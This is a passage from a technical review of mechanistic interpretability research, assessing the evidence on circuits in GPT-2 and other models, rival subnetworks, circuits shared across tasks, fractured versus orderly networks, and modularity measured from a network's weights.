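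Shi and colleagues also ran looser tests, which the circuit passed. It was more faithful than random circuits, even ones 90 percent as large as the whole model, so it is far from arbitrary. But it isn't the smallest circuit that works, since about 20 percent of its connections could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

### Unfamiliar inputs

If both names appear twice, for instance because someone inserts "Mary was happy" before the last clause, the three-step account predicts that the second step will drop both names and the model will have to guess. Wang and colleagues tried such prompts, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time, up from less than 1 percent. The increase partly confirms the account, but guessing would have produced errors about half the time.

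Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the isolated circuit on similar prompts and found that it did better than the model, with a lead of 2.72 compared with 2.12. When "Mary" appeared three times, the circuit's lead was 3.17 and the model's was 1.23.

The circuit's advantage came from how researchers isolate circuits. Wang and colleagues had kept the connections from the second "John" to the duplicate token heads and averaged out those from other words. The isolated circuit therefore never detects that "Mary" is repeated too, and always suppresses "John". In the intact model, several of the same heads respond about equally to both names. The original prompts could not have exposed this, because they repeated only "John".

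Nainani and colleagues then added ten connections from the second "Mary" to the circuit's original 110, without adding any heads. This brought the circuit's lead down to 77 percent of the model's, close to the 90 percent they had measured on the original prompts. The list of heads still fit the new prompts well, but the three-step account of their roles did not.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which the circuit and the model differ most. They compared the probabilities of every possible next word, not just the two names, using a divergence measure that is zero when the probabilities are identical. Across a million pairs of a prompt and a second sentence that supplied the replacement activity, the average divergence was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. For a circuit that completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year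 19", the average was 2.09 and the worst was 5.31.

The prompts on which the indirect object circuit did worst often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their test was also harsher than earlier ones, because the replacement activity could come from a sentence about a different object and place, whereas the original method changed only the names. Their prompts mentioned only eight objects, so there may well be other bad cases.

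An explanation can also fail because it simplifies what a single component does. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets correctly. They then simplified the vectors that determine where one attention head attends by keeping only four dimensions. The simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns seen in training, but often disagreed with it on new patterns, where the original was still almost perfect.

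A different simplification, forcing the head to attend only to its top-scoring position, would instead have led a researcher who relied on it to overestimate the original model. The change had no noticeable effect on new patterns, but the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training.

Friedman and colleagues found similar problems in models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. This is probably because a feature needed only for unusual inputs varies little in familiar data, so a method that keeps only the largest variations discards it. Simplicity and fit to the familiar data then both favour the wrong description. However, the models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one head at a time.

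### Two subnetworks with 96 edges in common

The tests so far concern a single circuit and variations on it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for rivals that differ as much as possible. They chose among the connections between components, called edges, of which there are about 32,500. Each edge $e$ has an adjustable number $l_e$, which a function $\sigma$ converts to a value between 0 and 1. After adding some random noise, the search keeps the edge if the value is above ½. A deleted edge passes on zeros, and the model's weights never change. Gradient training adjusts the numbers $l_e$ to reduce

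$$W + a\,S + b\,T + c\,O.$$

The term $W$ penalises wrong answers by the subnetwork, and $S$ penalises every edge it keeps. The term $T$ penalises subnetworks that leave the rest of the model able to do the task. The last term, $O$, penalises edges that belong to a subnetwork $R$ from an earlier search:

$$O = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e),$$

where $|E|$ is the total number of edges. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much the last three penalties count.

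The search found one subnetwork with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Each produced the right name every time, and they shared 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the 2,351 edges in either. Two random selections of these sizes would share only about 46 edges, so the overlap was about twice the chance level even though the search penalised overlap. The paper nonetheless describes it as close to what chance would produce. On eight other standard tasks, pairs of subnetworks overlapped by 5 to 11 percent.

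Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times and found subnetworks with about 930 edges on average. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20, which they take as evidence against a common core. I read it as evidence for one, because 20 random subnetworks of that size would share no edges, and these 11 alone were enough to get the right name more than 90 percent of the time.

From those 11 edges they extracted a chain of three that was right 86.7 percent of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to one attention head, and then to the output. They argue that none of the three edges is indispensable, since removing any one from the full model left accuracy above 99 percent. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31 percent. This is puzzling if the edges work as a chain, because removing one edge should already break it.

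When Chen and colleagues removed all three edges from subnetworks they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3 percent, about the level of guessing. When they banned the three edges from the search, they found no subnetwork with accuracy above 80 percent. They found accurate ones again only after they split the prompts by the order of the names. But within each half, the right answer is always the first name or always the second, so a subnetwork could succeed without detecting any repetition. Success on the split prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model can do the full task without the three edges.

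### Whether the search builds its own mechanism

A search over this many subnetworks might assemble a mechanism that the intact model never uses. Nainani and colleagues showed that merely isolating a circuit can create such a mechanism, and the three-edge chain looks like another example. Its attention head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues classed as negative name movers, and in the intact model it lowers the correct name's lead.

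In the isolated chain, nothing reaches the inputs that determine where the head attends, so it should attend equally to every word. It would then lower the score of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" appears twice, and "Mary" would end up with the higher score. If this reading is correct, the chain gets the right answer from a head that normally lowers that answer's score.

The two larger subnetworks don't seem to be independent mechanisms either. With the first one removed, the rest of the model was right only 46 percent of the time, although it still contained 1,193 of the second one's 1,289 edges. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second subnetwork works only when most of the model is switched off. By contrast, the model still works when it loses one of two twin heads.

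Chen and colleagues reply that, unlike backup heads, their subnetworks are already active when the model runs normally. That may be so, but a subnetwork's parts can be active without working together as they do in isolation.

Deleting edges by setting them to zero adds to the problem. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz set 12 neurons in a small language model to zero, which cut the right answer's lead by 27 percent on questions about capital cities. Replacing the neurons' activity with values recorded on questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed but that contained no detectable information about the question. A search that uses zeros may collect many edges that carry such signals.

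The objection doesn't rule out all the rivals, however. Chen and colleagues also tried a search method that replaces deleted edges with activity from other prompts. The lowest overlap between any two subnetworks was 6.4 percent when they only had to produce the right name, and 34 percent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Much of the variety had therefore come from too weak a requirement, but a good deal remained. With another method, which deletes edges one at a time, they changed only the order in which it processed the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits averaged about 353 edges, and only 174 were common to all of them.

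They also argue mathematically that rivals must exist. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, and there are more subnetworks than distinguishable patterns of output, at least two subnetworks must produce the same pattern. There are about $10^{1{,}940}$ ways to choose 1,000 edges from 32,500. If the score on each prompt can take 100 distinguishable values, 900 prompts allow $10^{1{,}800}$ patterns, so some subnetworks must produce the same one. With 1,000 prompts there are $10^{2{,}000}$ patterns, and a match is no longer guaranteed. The counting shows only that two subnetworks match each other, and it is a further assumption that they match the model.

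### Every subset of twelve neurons

If a group of components is small enough, a researcher can avoid the problems of searching by testing every subset, as Méloux and colleagues did for whole toy networks. Yavuz did this for groups of 12 neurons in three language models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activity from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate name to the answer. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

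Yavuz then patched all 4,096 subsets of each group. Across cases, the smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original lead for the right answer was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead.

Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing the results for one of the models, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Many of the questions also appear under more than one model, so the 28 cases are not independent.

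We should expect some difference of this kind, though, because the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose each neuron reduces the lead by 1. Overcoming a lead of 3.5 takes four neurons, and a group of 12 contains three separate sets of four. Overcoming a lead of 6.5 takes seven, and 12 neurons are too few for two separate sets of seven. In this example, each rival subset produces part of a single combined effect, and each part is large enough to change the answer. The same may be true of some of Chen and colleagues' subnetworks, since they too counted as successful if the right name came out ahead.

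### What small size is worth

If a small subnetwork does the task, a few of the model's parts can be enough, at least on the prompts tested and with the rest of the model replaced in a particular way. But the model may not normally rely on those parts. Chen and colleagues' search succeeded in all 20 runs, each time with a different set of edges. If exactly one of the 20 were the real mechanism, and size and accuracy were the only evidence, each would have a probability of about 5 percent. More plausibly, many of them are overlapping fragments of something larger, and each is small mainly because the search penalized edges.

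When the candidates differ in size, the smallest is not the most credible. The three-edge chain is far simpler than the circuit of 26 heads, but it probably uses its one attention head in a way the intact model does not. The larger circuit deserves more confidence because Wang and colleagues tested what individual heads do. They checked whether the name movers copy names and whether the S-inhibition heads signal a position or a name. A subnetwork selected only for its answers comes with no claims about what its parts do, so it has not passed tests like these.

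## Circuits for different tasks that share their parts

The indirect object circuit includes induction heads, which occur in many models and have a function unrelated to names, although labels such as "name mover" and "S-inhibition head" suggest that the circuit's heads exist for that task alone. If most of a circuit's parts also serve other tasks, the circuit is not a module in the sense of a part dedicated to one task, and an account that covers several tasks looks more attractive.

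### Induction heads

Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An induction head raises the score of "sat" as the next word, because "sat" followed "cat" the first time. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each word to the position after it, so the position of "sat" holds the information that the previous word was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head attends to that position and raises the score of the word there. This works for any words, including nonsense, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on random sequences that repeat. A head qualifies if it attends to the word that followed the current word last time and its output makes the model more likely to repeat that word.

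Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads produce most of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measured it by comparing the model's error at the 500th word with its error at the 50th. One-layer transformers, which cannot chain two heads together, never showed the sharp improvement that deeper ones did. When they changed the design so that a single head could also match on the preceding word, one-layer models showed it too. In small models with no MLP blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

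For large models, the main evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning was that the two appeared at the same point in training. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that both might result from a third change, such as the model learning to chain layers together. They also found that some induction heads do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the random-sequence test also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another matched lines by type, such as a month followed by a fruit, and placed about 65 percent of its attention correctly.

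Later work narrowed the claim. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identifies heads that matter when a prompt contains worked examples but don't show the induction pattern on random sequences. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats these heads and induction heads as distinct mechanisms, although it finds correlations between them.

### Names and colours

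An induction head is a single small part, so a whole circuit might still be specific to its task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the indirect object task with one about colours. In the colour task, the model sees a worked example, then reads that a table holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads, and first confirmed that it has an indirect object circuit much like the one in GPT-2 small.

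The colour circuit detects a repeated word (here "pencil") and copies the answer with mover heads, just as the name circuit does. But instead of inhibition heads, which mark a word to avoid, it uses "content gatherer" heads, which indicate the object that the question is about. Merullo and colleagues counted the most important heads in each circuit, 29 in one and 28 in the other. The circuits shared 25 of these heads, or 78 percent of the 32 distinct heads. Random selections of the same sizes would share about two.

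GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours on the table but chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time. Its three inhibition heads were active but attended to right and wrong colours alike. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with another head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent.

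The rise alone is not remarkable, since the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong. But the intervention also made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours and roughly tripled their direct contribution to the right answer. The explanation of the name task predicted both effects, even though nobody had used the colour task to construct it. A unifying account ought to make risky predictions of this kind.

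The 78 percent overlap is a poor guide to other pairs of tasks, because Merullo and colleagues already knew that the colour task called for a similar strategy. They also looked at two less similar tasks. A circuit for choosing a plausible end year for a war shared 3 of its 18 components with the indirect object circuit, and a circuit for naming capital cities shared 4 of its 16. But nine components in each of these two circuits were MLP blocks, which could not match because the search for the indirect object and colour circuits had considered only attention heads. Among heads alone, the overlaps are 3 of 9 and 4 of 7.

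### Removing another task's circuit

Two tasks might share a part because they use the same method, or because the model needs that part for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect object task, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions.

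For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts by importance and kept the top 10 percent. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that made this list in at least half of the examples. They then ablated each circuit and measured the damage to every task. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy lost on task $A$ after the removal of task $B$'s circuit. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

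$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers the model's addition score by 70 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 40 points on average, the gap is 30 points. A gap of zero means that removing a task's own circuit lowers the score on that task no more than removing another task's circuit does on average.

Li and Subramani did this once with heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with single neurons. They also used two ranking methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effect of patching each part without testing the parts separately.

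| Parts | Method | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6 percent | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4 percent | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 percent | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5 percent | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were thus much the same across examples, but also across tasks. Removing a circuit of neurons did more damage to its own task, but the circuit included very little of what the model used on any particular example.

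Overlap between circuits showed the same contrast. Li and Subramani measured it by dividing the number of parts two circuits share by the total number of distinct parts in the two. For neurons, the overlap between two tasks never exceeded 0.19, except for the two sets of science questions, where it was between 0.35 and 0.56. For heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, so changing the method altered a circuit more, on average, than changing the task did.

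The gap of 0.7 points is less informative than it looks, because these circuits consisted largely of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, and each circuit contains the top 10 percent, or 24 components. EAP-IG ranked MLP blocks so highly that they made up 93.5 percent of this model's circuits. Any two circuits were therefore bound to be similar, and removing either one deleted most of the model's MLP blocks, which would presumably ruin almost any task. With RelP, the circuits in the two Gemma models contained fewer MLP blocks and the gaps were 13 and 14 points, but the gaps in the other three models were about 1 point or less.

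Neuron circuits were also a much smaller part of the model, averaging about 2,200 of 240,000 neurons in Gemma 2 2B, so removing a circuit should do less general harm. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30 percent of neurons for each example instead of the top 10 percent, the gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points. The amount of the model removed therefore probably explains some of the difference between neurons and larger parts, but much of the difference remains.

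In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sent about three quarters of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which often means a head is idle. Another attended to whatever the task was about, such as the digits in addition and the names in the indirect object task.

Only addition showed clear signs of having a dedicated part at this level. When Li and Subramani removed only the components of the addition circuit that were absent from the comparison circuit, addition lost 95 percent of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25 percent.

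### Specialisation by word frequency

Two circuits can also look specialised when they do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, gave language models a copying task that suits induction heads. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and the first five again, and should then produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. They searched for circuits three times under each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits, each a set of connections between components.

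At first the circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the circuits for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model. Larger models also looked more specialised. On average, 74 percent of the connections in the smallest model's circuits appeared for all five samples of words, compared with 27 percent in the largest model.

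Yet each circuit also worked on words from the other bands. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the circuits averaged between 88 and 96 percent accuracy on their own band and between 86 and 95 percent on the others. Among these models, transfer was worst in the largest, where the circuit for common words was 71.7 percent accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the smaller size of the common-word circuits. They also swapped the models' internal activity between prompts from different bands. In the same four models, the output followed the swapped activity at least 94 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from one band.

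Connections that appeared for at least three of the five samples were enough to recover at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in these four models. Those that appeared for all five recovered between 14 and 67 percent. Redundancy could explain the difference. If a model has two interchangeable routes and each search keeps one at random, one of the two must appear in at least three of five searches. The connections found in at least three searches therefore always include a working route, but the same route has only a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in all five.

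Another of their results is harder to interpret. Adding a band's own connections to the strict core raised accuracy on other bands by 81 to 97 percent as much as it did on that band. But the gain on that band equals the whole difference in accuracy between the strict core and a full circuit, so the added connections may have included many that several bands share. Those connections would help the other bands too.

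A failure to find specialisation means little if the tests could not have detected it, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first word of the prompt determines whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven transformers learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and using the table depended on MLP blocks.

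The same search and transfer tests detected the difference in all six. The average overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. A circuit for one rule was right only 58 percent of the time on the other, where choosing at random between the two rules' answers would be right 50 percent of the time. This control shows that the tests can detect a large difference between mechanisms, but they might still miss a subtle one in a model trained on ordinary text.

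### Keeping a component or keeping a connection

Suppose a head in the toy transformer sends its output to four later components, and a search includes only one of those connections in the circuit. Edge-level tests keep that connection and replace what the head sends along the other three with activity from an altered prompt. Source-level tests, which are common, keep all four connections because the head belongs to the circuit, so they let the circuit use three connections that are not part of it.

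Bayat Makou and colleagues ran both tests on the strict core. In the largest model, the core was right about 12 percent of the time at edge level and 97 percent at source level, a gap of 85 points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. The gap was widest in the largest model because the core lacked most of what the task required, and the source-level test restored much of it.

The 25 heads that the name and colour circuits share could in principle send their output along different connections on the two tasks. Merullo and colleagues' intervention makes this less likely for the inhibition and mover heads, because the inhibition heads affected the mover heads as expected on the colour task. The intervention provides no such evidence for the heads that detect repetition.

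### How large a part is

A shared part is good evidence that two tasks use the same method only if unrelated tasks would seldom share it. Suppose an MLP block belongs to both circuits with probability 0.95 if the tasks use the same method and 0.9 if they don't. Finding it in both then multiplies the odds of a common method by only 1.06. For a head with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the factor is 8. The factor for the mover heads is probably between these two, since some of them also help to name capital cities.

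Either kind of sharing is evidence against modules that serve a single task. If every task needs the same MLP block, the block isn't dedicated to any of them, even if the tasks have no method in common. So evidence of reuse can undermine a modular account while giving little support to a unified one. The inhibition and mover heads are evidence both against single-task modules and for a unified account. They also count as a module in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, a unit that recurs across tasks.

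Whether two tasks share parts of a model depends on how large a part is. Suppose an MLP block has 1,000 neurons, of which 50 serve addition and a different 50 serve the indirect object task. The two tasks share the block but none of its neurons. Two researchers who both measured correctly would disagree about whether the model was modular if one examined blocks and the other examined neurons.

Tasks that rely on different heads can still look similar when the heads are grouped by what they do. In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the GPT-2 models, the ten most important heads for the name task and the ten most important for the colour task did not overlap. But Merullo and colleagues found that at least five of the heads for names, four movers and one that lowers scores, behaved the same way on the colour task. A researcher would therefore see a common method when comparing roles, but would conclude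 from the individual heads that the model handles the tasks separately.

Li and Subramani found no size of part that made circuits both stable across examples and specific to a task. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as those made of neurons and only slightly more stable. The models they tested were small by current standards, and none of the tasks required several steps or a long answer, so larger models might behave differently.

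For now, removing heads and MLP blocks to stop a model from doing one task will probably damage its performance on others. Removing neurons is more selective but can fail to disable the task. When Li and Subramani removed the neurons that recurred across examples of the indirect object task, the models' accuracy on that task did not change.

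## Two networks that draw the same picture differently

Overlap between circuits is evidence about how one model divides its work, but another model might divide the same work quite differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that draw visually identical pictures, for example of a skull. Single weights control recognisable features such as the mouth in only one network of each pair.

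### The evolved skull and the trained skull

For every pixel, each network receives its horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Each neuron inside the network also produces one number per pixel, so a researcher can display its activity as a picture. The finished picture shows the network's output for every input on the grid, a complete record that nobody could collect for a language model.

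One network of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more favourites. The site then randomly changed the networks that generated them, for example by adjusting a weight or adding a neuron, and showed the resulting pictures. Visitors could build on one another's pictures and didn't need a particular goal. The skull's ancestors first became symmetric, then came to look vaguely like a face, and only later turned into a skull.

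Kumar and colleagues trained the other network by gradient descent. They first rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered one that performs the same computation, because gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts on the original wiring. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colours of all 65,536 pixels.

In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and there are only 24 distinct patterns of activity. The trained skull network has many more patterns, most of them irregular, and symmetry appears only at the output.

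Kumar and colleagues also saw the difference when they varied one weight at a time. In the evolved skull network, one weight changed how far the mouth opened and another made an eye wink. In an evolved apple network, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Varying weights in the trained networks mostly distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. In the trained apple network, even a weight that changed the apple's size also changed the stem.

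Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks fractured, because separate computations draw the two sides of the skull, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such networks. Fracture is a lack of unity, and entanglement is a lack of modularity. The evolved network has both unity and modularity, because one part draws both eyes and a separate part draws the mouth.

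### What the comparison proves

A single such pair proves that identical outputs do not show whether a network is modular inside. The bias towards simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured can't distinguish the two networks either, since they compute practically the same function. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the situation in causal terms: two representations can agree on every observation and still disagree under intervention.

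The trained skull might still be orderly if its features lie along combinations of neurons. Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer's activity along the directions in which it varied most, but the patterns looked only slightly tidier. They also varied groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't favour any choice of axes. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one still lost its structure. Networks built entirely from ReLU neurons were disorderly too. A researcher using a more flexible, non-linear translation might find order in the trained skull, but Sutter and colleagues showed that the same method might find that order in almost any network.

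Kumar and colleagues judged by eye whether a change was "meaningful". They chose the published examples to be typical while still showing both kinds of network at their best. They released the full set but did not report how many of the changes were meaningful.

The pair also does not show how common fractured networks are. Each target picture came from a tidy evolved network, so a tidy solution was certain to exist, which is not guaranteed for ordinary images and text. Training also covered every pixel, so a network could draw the two sides separately without losing accuracy. By contrast, the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied had to learn a method that also worked for problems it had not seen.

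It is also unclear whether gradient descent is to blame. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues describe, Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolution but made Picbreeder pictures the explicit target. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than the method of adjusting the weights, though a network can be larger than necessary without being entangled.

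### Getting order from gradient descent

Two later papers found that gradient descent can sometimes produce an orderly network, at least for networks that draw pictures. If it never could, the prior probability that a modular explanation is correct would be close to zero for nearly every network in use.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's wiring pattern and retrained the remaining weights. The result was partly orderly, with many symmetric neurons. They also started from densely connected networks and repeatedly looked for pairs of neurons in the same layer that behaved almost alike, removing one of each pair and retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features much clearer. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not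 make the features much clearer, so one could not have identified the orderly network by counting weights.

To compare networks, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. A network's score is the fraction of its weights that pass this test. For each picture, the score peaked at an intermediate number of layers. The score is an imperfect measure of modularity because a weight that does almost nothing also passes.

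They offer a mathematical explanation for the peak, which doesn't work as it stands. It concerns the share $\rho$ of low-error weight settings in which each neuron has only a few inputs. If the picture needs $P$ basic parts and the network has $L$ layers of $W$ neurons, their bound is

$$\rho \le \frac{W!}{(W-P)!\;W^{P(L-1)}}.$$

They say the bound predicts a share close to 1 at the best width and depth. For a picture with seven parts that each combine two inputs, their formulas give a best network 14 neurons wide and three layers deep. But at that size the bound limits the share to less than two in a billion, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

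Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to make gradient descent produce orderly networks directly. (Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the skull comparison.) While training a network to draw a picture, they trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activity, and penalised the first when the reconstruction was poor. With the penalty, a network trained to draw a butterfly had more symmetric neurons and drew almost the same picture, losing a little detail in the body. The method did not work from every random start.

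The penalty also helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97. Sheppard and colleagues trained it on half of the 9,312 problems and counted the steps until it answered 99 percent of the others correctly. With weight decay alone, the median was 98,000 steps. Adding the best version of the penalty reduced the median to 8,000. Regular activity therefore seems to help a network generalise, although the researchers had tuned the penalty by trial and error.

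However, a layer's activity can be regular even if its neurons don't do separate jobs. If they all did the same thing, the layer would be very easy to compress. One of the butterfly networks did contain many redundant neurons.

### Signs of fracture in language models

For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They take this as clear evidence that the model used different mechanisms to add different things. GPT-4 did not make this mistake.

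Uneven behaviour is weaker evidence than that. GPT-3 might have had a single adding mechanism and misread the numbers of birds, much as the model that Feucht and colleagues tested often added correctly but then named the wrong month. GPT-4's improvement is just as hard to interpret because, by the argument from the skull, correct answers don't show that separate mechanisms have merged. Internal evidence, such as the crude rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic neurons, is more relevant, although the same neurons can also fit a more unified account.

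Sheppard and colleagues consider the evidence on large models mixed. Researchers have found that language models represent days of the week and colours in orderly geometric arrangements, but GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 percent less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may handle well-covered topics in a unified way and rare ones in a fractured way. They also mention a contrary view from Nick Cammarata's 2026 article "Neural networks are already clean".

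A more direct test is to disrupt a model's use of a fact in one task and see whether it can still use the fact in others. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) runs this test on OLMo-2-7B, with tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions and checking whether a statement is true. The disruption should damage the other tasks too if the model stores the fact once, but only the targeted task if it stores the fact separately for each.

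### Clusters in the weights

Ordinary networks rarely come with an evolved twin for comparison, so researchers have also looked for modules in the weights themselves. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each network as a web of neurons, with the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. An algorithm divided the neurons into 12 groups, $X_1$ to $X_{12}$, so as to keep strong connections within groups. The score for a division was

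$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{\text{connection strength leaving } X_i}{\text{total connection strength at } X_i}.$$

Dividing the score by 12 gives roughly the average share of a group's connection strength that leads outside the group. A lower share means a more clustered network. For comparison, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the division.

| Network | Share leaving the group | Same weights, shuffled |
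|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Digit recognition, 90% of connections removed | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| The same, trained with dropout | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| VGG on small photographs, no dropout or removal | 68.2% | 31.8% |
| ResNet-50 on large photographs | 34.4% | 34.9% |

All the digit networks in the table were more clustered than all 50 of their shuffled versions, and ResNet-50 was more clustered than all 100 of its shuffled versions. But the differences were mostly small, and the first VGG network was far less clustered than its shuffled versions. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Even in the most clustered digit network in the table, over two thirds of a typical group's connection strength leads to other groups.

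A group of strongly connected neurons also need not have a recognisable function. Filan and colleagues trained ten networks without dropout to memorise 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. These networks were about as clustered as those that recognised digits, although random labels contain no meaningful parts for modules to represent. Networks that could not learn their random labels were no more clustered than their shuffled versions, so clustering seems to accompany learning of any kind.

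*Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) groups neurons by how similar they are, not by their weights, and looks for the division with the greatest similarity within groups. It warns that modularity in this mathematical sense differs from an engineer's idea of a functional module. Ablation comes closer to the engineer's meaning. Using it, Li and Subramani found that sets of neurons are fairly specific to a task, but sets of heads and whole MLP blocks mostly are not.

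### What makes a network modular

Filan and colleagues removed connections because a pressure to have few of them plausibly produces modularity in living things. They cite a 2013 paper by Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson on the evolutionary origins of modularity. Suppose, for example, that a task has two unrelated halves, and a layer has 10 inputs and 10 neurons for each half. Connecting every input to every neuron takes 400 connections, of which 200 run between the halves. If only accuracy counts, those 200 can stay as long as their effects cancel out. If there is also a penalty for each connection, removing them halves the penalty and leaves two separate modules.

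The argument works only if the task can be divided. Filan and colleagues tested this with images of two digits side by side. Some networks had to add two random digits and give the last digit of the sum, so they could usefully process the two halves of the image separately. Others only had to name a single digit that always appeared in both halves. After most connections were removed, the share of connections leaving a group was 6 percentage points below the shuffled level in the adding networks, but only about 1 point below it in the naming networks.

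In small convolutional networks, which scan an image with repeated filters, however, removing connections never made the trained weights more clustered than all their shuffled versions. Training for sparse weights is therefore a reason to expect some modularity, but it does not guarantee it.

A network's starting weights can affect how modular it becomes more than either the task or a penalty on connections does. Filan and colleagues assigned neurons to ten groups before training, weakened the connections between groups by 40 percent and strengthened those within groups. After training and the removal of 90 percent of connections, 48 percent of a typical group's connection strength led outside it, compared with 74 percent in networks with ordinary starting weights. Both kinds of network recognised about 98 percent of new digits. As with the two skulls, a researcher who knew the task and how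 well a network does it could not infer how modular the network is.

### The prior for a new network

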